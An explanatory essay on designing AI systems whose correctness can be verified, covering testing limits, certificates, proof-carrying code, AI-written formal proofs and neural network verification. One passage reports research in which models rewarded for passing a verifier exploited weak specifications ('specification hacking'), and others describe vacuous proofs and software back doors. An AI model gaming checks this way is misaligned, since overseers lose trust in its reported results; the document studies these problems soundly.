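# Designing AI systems so that their correctness can be verified, and how secrecy limits outside checks

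## What verifiability means and why it has to be designed in

Verifiability is the degree to which evidence can show that a system meets its requirements. The idea comes from safety engineering, where the maker of an aircraft or a railway signal has to satisfy an authority before it enters service. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because banks, hospitals and governments now let computer systems make decisions that nobody can check just by looking at the result. How verifiable such a system is depends partly on how its developers build it and partly on how much of it outsiders may see. Many owners keep the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) private.

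Evidence is anything that gives a sceptical reviewer good reason to accept a claim about the system, such as a proof, a test result or a log. A system can be correct without being verifiable if its users have only the maker's word that it makes no mistakes.

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, define verifiability as the ability of an artefact, such as an algorithm or a piece of code, to be shown compliant with its requirements. They wrote as a working group of engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway SNCF and others, who wanted to know what a machine-learning system would need before anyone could certify it. They divide verifiability into testability and provability. Testability is the extent to which running the system on chosen cases can verify its properties. Provability is the extent to which mathematics can guarantee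 them, and it comes in two forms:

- With provability by design, the developers turn the desired property into a constraint on the model. They then have to prove that any model obeying the constraint has the property, and that their model obeys it. An estimator of braking distance, for instance, should never give a shorter distance for a higher speed, and its developers can choose a structure in which the output can only rise with speed.
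- With provability after training, the developers train the model first and then run a verification tool on the finished product. The tool may find a proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

Verifying a system means showing that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Validation is the separate task of showing that the specification describes what people need. For example, an employer might specify that hiring software must ignore an applicant's gender, and verify that it does. The specification would still fail validation if the software disadvantaged women through other facts correlated with gender.

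According to the chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, on the international safety standard IEC 61508, what software is "intended to do" must remain partly informal, and engineers capture it in the specification only as far as they can. No proof can therefore completely close the gap between the specification and the intention. The problem is worse in machine learning, which developers often use because they cannot write the specification. Nobody has defined a pedestrian in terms of pixels, for example. But developers can pick out narrower properties and state them exactly. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends the same for software in general. No system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, it argues, so a useful claim must specify which ones it covers.

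### How far testing can go

Testing is the most familiar kind of evidence, and its first limit is the number of possible inputs. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and at a billion tests per second it would take about 585 years to test them all. A program that takes an image or a paragraph of text has vastly more. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) concludes that no amount of testing can make an observer certain of what a program would do in an untested case. It gives the example of back doors, which are hidden changes that make software misbehave only on special inputs known to an attacker. Random tests will almost never hit such an input.

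With ordinary software, analysts can partly get round this. They read the code, see that it treats every input in some class identically, and test one member of the class instead of all of them. This mostly doesn't work for neural networks. Delseny and colleagues point out that nearly every input to a network runs through the same code, so a tester can execute every line with a single image and learn very little. The differences in behaviour come from the weights, and nobody has a good general way to sort the inputs into classes that the weights treat alike.

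The second limit is statistical, and a short calculation shows how hard it bites. Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 trials. That is good enough for many uses, and the tests can be run in an afternoon.

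The most dangerous equipment needs stronger evidence. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) cites a requirement of less than one failure per billion hours for some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft. Under the same rule, showing that the equipment meets this requirement would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. If a failure occurs and the engineers fix it, the program is new and the count restarts from zero.

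The obvious ways to shorten the testing help less than one would hope. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined several of them. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would cut 340,000 years of testing to 34, but fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten. The paper also tried extrapolating from the way the failure rate drops as programmers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the model required the removal of 23 bugs, and finding the last one would by itself take hundreds of thousands of years. The only favourable case was a system that rarely receives inputs. With one input a month, and a tenth of a second to test each, the expected test time fell to 16 days. A flight control system takes ten or more inputs per second, so its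 makers would gain little from this.

Computers have become much cheaper since then, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible. They argue that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the test oracle (whatever decides if each answer was right) judges correctly. The 3/n rule assumes that the oracle detects every failure, that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the failure probability stays constant. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for machine learning. An automatic oracle for a vision system is hard to build without using more machine learning. In a simulator, the right answer is known because the simulator drew the stop sign itself, but someone then has to show that the simulated street is enough like a real one. A bound on the average failure rate also gives no protection against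 a person who searches for a failing input and submits it every time.

### Rice's theorem and the argument for design

Analysing programs instead of running them also has limits, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it behaves correctly. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish. In 1953 H. G. Rice extended this result to every nontrivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

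Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program ever prints the word "approved". For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then prints "approved". The new program prints the word if and only if Q finishes, so the tool could tell us whether any program finishes. Turing had already proved that this is impossible, so no such tool can exist.

Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works on *every* program, but engineers routinely prove things about particular programs. This is called formal verification, the use of mathematics, usually with software tools, to show that a property holds for every permitted input. A tool can even be right every time it answers, as long as it is allowed to give up sometimes. The theorem also depends on programs that might run forever. A neural network that performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps always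 finishes, and on a digital computer it has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. The obstacle is the amount of computation required.

Kroll and colleagues conclude from these limits that observers can never be certain that a system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. This is good practical advice, but it does not follow from Rice's theorem. It can turn out to be possible to prove that a program has a property even though nobody planned for such a proof, and provability after training, in the sense of Delseny and colleagues, relies on that possibility. But designers who leave this to chance have no reason to expect that they will be able to find a proof.

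The Heartbleed flaw, for example, was a common programming error in code that much of the internet relied on. Anyone could read the code, but the error went unnoticed for two years. Leading commercial tools built to find that class of error missed it because its structure differed slightly from what they could detect. Some programming languages make this mistake impossible to write, so a developer who uses one gets, without extra work, a guarantee that two years of public inspection did not provide.

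*Accountable Algorithms* makes a second argument, which doesn't depend on Rice's theorem and is arguably better. Some evidence exists only if the designers arranged to create it. For example, the operator of a lottery, such as the one the United States uses to allot a limited number of visas, could run the draw a thousand times in a few minutes and publish the result it liked best. Every one of those results is a possible outcome of an honest draw, so no later analysis, including of the code or the list of winners, could detect the cheating. The designers have to build in a way of binding the operator to a single draw beforehand.

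The same thinking lies behind programs that attach to each answer a proof anyone can check, and behind networks structured so that a property can be proved. Littlewood and Strigini likewise want engineers to favour designs that support better evidence, with both statistical testing and formal proof in mind from the start. They also caution that nobody systematically collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. A proof can rest on a wrong assumption or a faulty tool, so it greatly reduces doubt but does not remove it.

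### Three links from the need to the running system

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the diagnostic system answering its queries today does what its patients need. The evidence has to cover three links, and if any link breaks, the rest are worthless.

**From need to specification.** This is the validation problem described above. The US Federal Aviation Administration called this link *intent* when it tried to reduce certification to a few "overarching properties". Intent requires the defined functions to be correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.

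**From specification to the system built.** The administration uses *correctness* to mean that the system built meets its specification. It adds *innocuity*, meaning that any part of the system the specification does not call for must have no unacceptable effect on safety. Innocuity matters for machine learning because training can produce behaviour that no one asked for. Failures at this stage can be fatal, as with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that went into use on the basis of its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug allowed unsafe doses, and Kroll and colleagues count six accidents and three deaths.

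**From the system built to the one running.** Model identity means that the model now answering is the one the assessors examined. Engineers can easily break this identity by accident. They often compress a network to fit a smaller computer, for example by storing its numbers in 16 bits instead of 64, and a property proved of the original may not hold for the compressed version. Delseny and colleagues therefore want developers to recheck such properties on the final platform. Someone can also break the identity deliberately. Even if an agency publishes its rule in full, a person it turns down can wonder whether it applied that rule or an official decided on a whim. Logs alone do not settle this, because they are ordinary files that whoever controls the computer can rewrite.

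Research on AI verification has focused mostly on the second link, which is the mathematical one. The third link is often harder to check for an outsider using an online service, because the operator can replace the model at any time without telling anyone.

### Who has to be convinced

Evidence that satisfies one audience may be useless to another. A developer can run any test and read any file. A regulator may have the legal power to see some of this and the staff to interpret it. The public can see only what someone publishes. Kroll and colleagues consider evidence most valuable for accountability when it convinces the public and contains nothing too sensitive to release.

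*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) starts from what users, regulators and developers each need to verify. A user might want to know whether a translation service protects confidential documents. A regulator might want to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. A developer might want to know whether its competitors are following good safety practice, because if it cannot tell, it has a reason to cut corners itself. The paper calls a statement a "verifiable claim" if it is precise enough to be false and if evidence and argument can bear on how likely it is to be true. This standard is deliberately looser than formal verification, and it covers the developer's conduct as well as the system's behaviour.

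Brundage and colleagues organise their material with a scheme from the aviation and nuclear industries that separates claims, arguments and evidence. The claim might be that a train's automatic brake stops it in time, and the evidence a log of ten thousand test stops. The argument connects the two, for instance by giving reasons to think that the test track resembles the real line in winter. Developers tend to publish claims and sometimes evidence. But the assumptions behind a figure like 3/n have to be stated in the argument, so a reviewer who never sees it cannot judge how far to trust the figure. Brundage and colleagues concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and a promise to act in society's interests is surely one of them until it is made more specific.

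How much an outsider can check depends on access. With black-box access, an outsider can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights, internal activity and code. Outsiders often get only black-box access because these internals are trade secrets, commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its owner keeps it secret. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have justifiable concerns about commercial secrets, personal information and misuse, but object when developers use those concerns to evade scrutiny.

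## Results that carry a proof anyone can check

An outsider with only black-box access to a program can sometimes still be sure that its answer is right. This works when the program also returns a certificate, which is extra output that lets someone else check the answer. A much smaller program, called the checker, reads the input, the answer and the certificate, then accepts or rejects the answer. The original program can be huge, badly written, secret or even malicious, because nobody has to trust it.

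### The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198

Suppose a program claims that the largest whole number dividing both 252 and 198 is 18. As a certificate it returns the numbers 4 and −5, which satisfy

4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18

The checker first divides 252 and 198 by 18 and gets exactly 14 and 11, so 18 divides both. It then confirms that 4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 · 252 and 5 · 198, and therefore their difference, 18. No number larger than 18 can divide 18, so 18 is the greatest common divisor.

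The program probably found 4 and −5 with the extended version of Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders: 252 = 1 · 198 + 54, then 198 = 3 · 54 + 36, then 54 = 1 · 36 + 18, and finally 36 = 2 · 18 with no remainder. The last nonzero remainder, 18, is the greatest common divisor. Working backwards, 18 = 54 − 36 = 54 − (198 − 3 · 54) = 4 · 54 − 198, and since 54 = 252 − 198, this equals 4 · 252 − 5 · 198. The checker runs none of these steps and its verdict doesn't depend on them, so the check would be just as valid if the program had guessed the two numbers.

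The checker rejects every wrong answer, even from a program designed to deceive. Suppose the program returns 9, which also divides both numbers. Its certificate would need whole numbers a and b with 252a + 198b = 9, but none exist, because the left side is always a multiple of 18 and 9 is not. The program can still attach the wrong coefficients to a right answer. The checker then rejects that answer too, so the user loses a correct result but never accepts a false one.

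### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns a certificate with each output, and argues that only such algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. It calls for a simple checker and says the user should also be able to understand why the certificate proves the answer, as with the divisibility argument above. The user doesn't need to understand how the program found the certificate or why one always exists.

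One example amounts to splitting a group of people into two teams so that nobody shares a team with someone they dislike. If a split exists, the program returns the list of teams as the certificate. If none exists, it returns a ring with an odd number of people in which each dislikes the next. Teams would have to alternate around the ring, but with an odd number of people the last would land on the same team as the first, so anyone can see that no split is possible. Proving that such a ring exists whenever a split doesn't requires a theorem, but the user doesn't need the theorem to check the result.

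Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the survey, came to certifying algorithms through a bug in LEDA, their software library for graphs and geometry. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), the developers adopted the approach around 1995 and reimplemented the library's algorithms. At first they argued that the checkers were so simple that their correctness was evident. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) presents a method for formally proving the checkers correct. This is feasible because a checker may fit on one page even when the program it checks does not.

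Certificates also let developers test the program on any input without knowing the answer beforehand, because the checker can serve as the test oracle.

McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but also of many problems for which nobody has found a natural certificate. They prove that every deterministic program can be made certifying in a weak sense, but the construction requires a proof that the program is correct, so it is little help to someone who lacks one. A certificate also covers only one answer, and the program may fail on the next input. A certificate cannot prove an answer correct if nobody can write the specification, as with many diagnoses and loan decisions. Certificates suit owners who want to keep their software private, because the checker never needs to see it.

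### Code that arrives with a safety proof

The same idea can cover a whole program, so that one check is good for every later run. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), applied it to the kernel, the core of an operating system. An application may want to run its own code there for speed, but the kernel has no reason to trust that code. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), sets out the method in detail:

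1. The consumer, here the operating system, publishes a safety policy that defines which operations are allowed and under what conditions.
2. The producer compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The consumer calculates a logical formula from the code it received. If the formula is provable, the code is safe.
4. A short validator checks that the attached proof really proves this formula. The consumer can then run the code as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

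Because the consumer derives the formula from the code it receives, an attacker gains nothing by tampering with the code or the proof. Most changes make validation fail, and if validation still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. Necula contrasts this with digital signatures, which show who supplied the code. Trusted suppliers make mistakes, so faulty code can carry a valid signature. With proof-carrying code, the consumer has to trust only the validator and the soundness of its own policy.

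Necula's main example is a hand-optimised machine-code routine that adds up the integers in a list. The consumer's safety policy requires the routine to read only valid memory and to return an integer. It does not require that integer to be the sum, so a routine that always returned zero could pass the same check. Casual readers often assume that a proof about verified code covers more than it does.

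### Specification, code, proof and checker

Current tools aim at correctness as well as safety. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give a small example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program adds the whole numbers from 0 to n, and it has these parts:

- The specification consists of a precondition, that n is not negative, and a postcondition, that the result equals n(n + 1)/2.
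- The code is a loop that adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n.
- The proof is mainly a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here it is that after i passes the total is i(i + 1)/2. At the start both sides are zero. If the statement holds after i passes, the next pass adds i + 1, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same statement for i + 1. When the loop stops, i equals n, and the invariant has become the postcondition.
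- The checker is Dafny's verifier, which confirms each of these steps.

Verus does the same job for programs in Rust, a widely used systems language. Dafny and Verus hand the logical steps to an automatic solver and need human or AI help only where the solver gets stuck. Lean, which mathematicians also use for computer-checked proofs, instead builds a complete proof, and a small kernel checks every step. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, point out that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, while nobody can recheck a Verus verdict outside Verus. This gives Lean an advantage when a sceptical outsider wants to check a result.

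Language models fit this division of labour well because the checker rejects the plausible nonsense they sometimes produce. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle, since the checker only has to examine a proof that someone else has supplied. However, you learn very little when no proof is found. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, had the model Claude Opus 4.6 write 189 small programs. About 60% of the programs passed every test but could not be proved correct or proved wrong by the model in up to 50 attempts each way.

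### How well AI systems write the proofs

In September 2025, how often AI models could write code and prove it correct depended heavily on the language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on writing both code and proof from a formal specification, a task the paper names vericoding. Together the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model managed it. The best single model reached 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Most tasks allowed five attempts.

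VeriContest is a set of 1,007 competition programming problems in Rust. When it came out in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, had a reported score of 13.95%. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues reported translating each program and its specification into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

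That comparison favors the newer result, as Serbanuta and colleagues acknowledge, because GPT-5.5 had a single try at a Verus proof, while Opus 5.5 could submit up to 40 times and read Lean's error messages in between. They therefore also ran Opus 5.5 on the benchmark's own Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and allowing ten tries each. It solved 49, but only 18 on the first try. The researchers built the tool they were testing, but this is less of a concern for the proofs, all of which Lean's kernel checked, than for the translated specifications. The benchmark's test suites confirmed 658 of these specifications. For most of the rest, the evidence is a review by an AI agent, which in some groups covered only a sample.

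VeriContest also supplies the code and the specification, so the model only has to write the proof. Larger software is harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 43 real software repositories, in which an agent writes all the code and proves that it meets every specification. The best agent finished 27 of them, and ten were not finished by any agent. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) gave agents finished Rust programs to prove correct in Lean, with a limit of 100 tool calls per program. Opus 5.5 proved 73% of the 159 programs correct, but only half of the harder ones. *SeVerus* (2026) reports that the best agent in an earlier study solved more than 80% of 849 proof tasks from real systems written in Verus.

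### "Verified but Vacuous"

All these scores count proofs that a checker accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, a paper from November, ask what such a count is worth when the AI writes the specification too. They separate three levels of checking:

- **Acceptance:** the verifier finds no error.
- **Binding:** at least one postcondition refers to a definition in a separate specification file, so the proof has some connection to a stated requirement.
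- **Fidelity:** the specification captures what the user wanted.

The researchers first reproduced an existing method, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and then translates it into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they made ten attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one tied to a definition in the specification. On two larger problem sets, Dafny accepted 97% and 92% of the programs, and 2.7% and 2.3% of those accepted had a postcondition tied to a definition in the specification.

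The likely cause is the example in the prompt, which they copied from the original method. It has no postcondition and only lists the expected results for a few inputs. Dafny assumes these results are correct during verification and tests them only when the program runs. So for most of these programs, Dafny had proved little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. The 99.1% was therefore not evidence that the programs gave correct results, although 92.6% of all attempts did pass HumanEval's basic tests.

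The 1.9% figure also needs care. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference does not by itself make a proof empty. A program that doubles a number might state directly that its result equals 2x, which is a complete specification but fails the binding check because it mentions no separate definition. A definition that is true of every number passes the check, even though it does not constrain the result. The 94.7% of accepted programs with no postcondition are stronger evidence than the 1.9%, because the verifier had no general statement about their results to prove.

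The second experiment tested the researchers' own system, which rejects any component that fails the binding check, on two sets of Rust problems. On one set, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. This can happen when a specification is too weak. For example, if the specification for "find the largest number in the list" requires only that the result not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 can have a valid proof.

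Some of these failures may have other causes, such as an error in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust. But tests can also miss a bad specification when the program is correct. The researchers therefore took 1,316 programs from the second set that had been verified and had passed the tests, and checked whether each specification would accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Only 535 specifications, or 41%, did both. So most of these working programs had a sound proof of something other than the requirement. All of these results come from one model, and newer models may do better.

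### Writing the specification

Miranda, Daruru and colleagues found the same weakness in a different way in *VeriBench* (2026). They gave coding agents 896 Python tasks and asked them to write a Lean version of each, with theorems about it. The score is a geometric mean of five factors, so a poor result on any one of them lowers the total sharply. Codex scored 0.42, Claude Code 0.36 and Leanstral-v2 0.23. One factor measures how much of a human-curated set of reference theorems the agent's theorems cover, and no agent scored above 0.11 on it. This figure is rough because a language model estimated the coverage, and its ratings correlated at 0.70 with those of human raters. Miranda and colleagues call specification writing a "candidate bottleneck" at least as severe as finding proofs.

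In VeriContest's original evaluation, writing proofs was harder than writing specifications. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 48% of the problems and an acceptable proof for 14%. Five months later, Opus 5.5 had nearly removed the proof bottleneck on that benchmark. Serbanuta and colleagues did not retest specification writing, so it may have improved quickly too.

A weak specification might do little harm when an honest programmer writes the code, but a model rewarded for passing verification can learn to exploit it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models whenever Dafny accepted their programs. The rate of verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the rise came from models exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the problems, which Tan calls specification hacking. After Tan removed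 the vulnerable tasks and let the models respond to Dafny's feedback over several turns, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Even careful specifications leave things out. Breen and colleagues verified programs for 75 of 100 easy competition problems, then ran them against the competition's tests. Only 32 passed, and the other 43 ran out of time or memory. None gave a wrong answer. The specifications did not cover speed, and a slow, simple program is easier to prove correct.

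Tools can catch some of these errors. Ye and colleagues let an agent submit a formal proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, or that the reference code violates it, and this exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. The method works for specifications that demand too much, but not for those that demand too little, because they produce no contradiction. In one of their examples, a rule requires a new bank account to have a balance of zero. Taken alone, that rule would permit a program that wipes every other account while creating the new one.

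### What still has to be trusted

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the evidence to mean what it says. For AI-written code with a proof, it contains at least the following:

- The checker. Lean's kernel is a few thousand lines long, and programmers have reimplemented it independently so that one version can check another. A flaw here would be serious, because anyone who can prove a single contradiction can prove anything.
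- The rules on what counts as a proof. Dafny and Lean let a user assume a statement without proving it, which is handy in a draft and fatal in a final version. Bursuc and colleagues screened for this trick. Serbanuta and colleagues also required the theorem to be identical, byte for byte, to the one they had set, and allowed only Lean's three standard axioms.
- The translation and the compiler. The theorem is often about a Lean copy of the program, while the computer runs something compiled from the original. Serbanuta and colleagues compared the two on 19,555 test cases and found no difference, so this link rests on testing.
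- The hardware. McConnell and colleagues mention the bug in Intel's Pentium processor, which escaped the maker's tests. No proof about source code would have exposed it.
- The specification.

The translation can hide real bugs. Li and Wang replaced the computer's rounded decimals with exact numbers, and many of its fixed-size integers with unlimited ones, to make the mathematics manageable. They acknowledge that their proofs concern idealised computations. A proof about unlimited integers would miss a bug that Amrollahi and colleagues describe, in which adding two large numbers exceeded the biggest value the machine could store. That bug sat in Java's standard search routine for nearly a decade.

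A certificate for a single answer requires much less trust. To accept that 18 is the greatest common divisor, a user has to trust the checker, the machine it runs on, and the definition of a common divisor. The user doesn't have to trust the compiler or hardware that produced the answer, because the check applies to the answer the user received.

### Cheap proofs and the cost of saying what you want

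Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream by lowering its cost. Researchers needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel. That is about half a working day per line of code, which for most software would cost more than the bugs do. Having AI write the proofs would lower that cost, and the AI's unreliability would hardly matter because a checker rejects every invalid proof. The VeriContest run supports his argument about cost, at less than two dollars a problem, but it used short competition programs with specifications that experts had already written, and these are a different kind of program from seL4.

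*When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) is by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and so has a stake in the answer. It describes an experiment in which Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any data under a gigabyte and at every compression level. Few people would have expected this a year earlier. But the theorem would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. We know from the library's ordinary tests that the Lean version compresses data in the format other software expects.

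Kleppmann and de Moura both acknowledge the objection that a proof is only as good as its specification. Kleppmann says the challenge will move to the specification, and counts this as progress because a specification is far easier to write than a proof. That is true, but a reviewer needs to compare reading the specification with reading the code. In Li and Wang's benchmark the average program has 171 lines and its specification 87, so the reviewer saves about half the reading, and the remaining half is in a language few programmers know. For some cases, de Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and having the AI prove that the fast one always gives the same result. This should work well for sorting or compression, but it doesn't help with tasks where nobody can write even the slow version.

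De Moura also wants the verifier to be open source and independent of the company that supplies the AI, because a vendor that checks its own output has a conflict of interest. But outsiders can use an independent verifier only if they have something to check. A theorem about a program contains the program or a translation of it, so rechecking the proof ordinarily requires seeing the code. An owner who wants to keep the code secret can publish certificates for individual answers, where these exist, or use zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement about hidden data is true.

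## Neural networks built so that their properties can be proved

The proofs described so far concern programs that a person or a model wrote line by line. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights rather than from written code, but the network is still a long sequence of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. A tool can work out what that sequence does to a whole region of inputs at once.

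A region is usually defined by a range for each input. For example, it might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. The tool tries to prove that the output has some property everywhere in the region. Whether it succeeds, and how long it takes, depends heavily on how the designers built and trained the network.

### A network small enough to prove by hand

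Many networks consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and this network:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the specification requires that y is never negative. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, carries a range of possible values through each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], and so does h₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting the highest value of h₂ from the lowest value of h₁ gives −1, and subtracting the lowest value of h₂ from the highest value of h₁ gives 2. So y lies in [−1, 2], which neither proves nor refutes the requirement.

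The value −1 can't occur. It would need h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 together, but h₁ is zero only when both inputs are zero, and then h₂ is zero too. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both units depend on the same inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) give the general rule for a layer in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The lower bound combines each positive weight with the lower end of its input's range, and each negative weight with the upper end. They also show that the error can grow quickly with depth. When they replaced tighter bounds with intervals inside a two-layer network, the result barely changed. With six layers, the final bounds moved by more than 700, which left them correct but useless.

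A better method, CROWN, encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Since h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂ here, it follows that

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2 ≥ −1/2

This halves the error but still doesn't prove the requirement. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ does:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
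- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0, and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.

The algebra matters as much as the split, because only the formula shows that x₁ cancels. Plain intervals would still give −1 in the first case.

Interval arithmetic and CROWN are *sound*, meaning that they never prove a false claim, but they can end without an answer. Splitting makes a method *complete*, meaning that it finds either a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. The unit h₁ needed no split because its input is never negative, but each unit whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. With k such units there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, which can take too long to check.

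### From Reluplex to VNN-COMP 2026

Before *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), dedicated verification tools could handle only very small networks, for example with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* verified properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, taken from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. The researchers proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course.

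Checking every case separately would have required up to 2³⁰⁰ checks, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex delays splitting the problem into cases. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function. It then corrects the violations one at a time and splits on a unit only occasionally, and many units need neither step.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But unless P = NP, every complete method will be very slow on some networks.

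Verification tools have improved greatly on the networks that people actually build. Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has run them on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July results. The problems still include 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, some of which originally took days or never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

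The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Here are its results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
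| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every query on VGG-16, by far the largest network, but some of those queries allow only a single pixel to change. It failed on 77 queries for the vision transformers, which are nearly two thousand times smaller. Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two processors, which left the bounds identical and cut peak memory by 34–39% on networks with wide layers. However, when the tool also splits cases, most of the memory goes to the adjustable slopes of the straight lines, which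 this technique does not divide.

### How far to trust a verdict

Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108 queries. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Eight other tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers.

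Such errors are easy to miss because, under the rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries. The benchmark's creators had filtered out images with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's method may suit transformers, but the tool was weak on most other image benchmarks, with 35 proofs on CIFAR-100, and the organisers penalised ten of its answers elsewhere.

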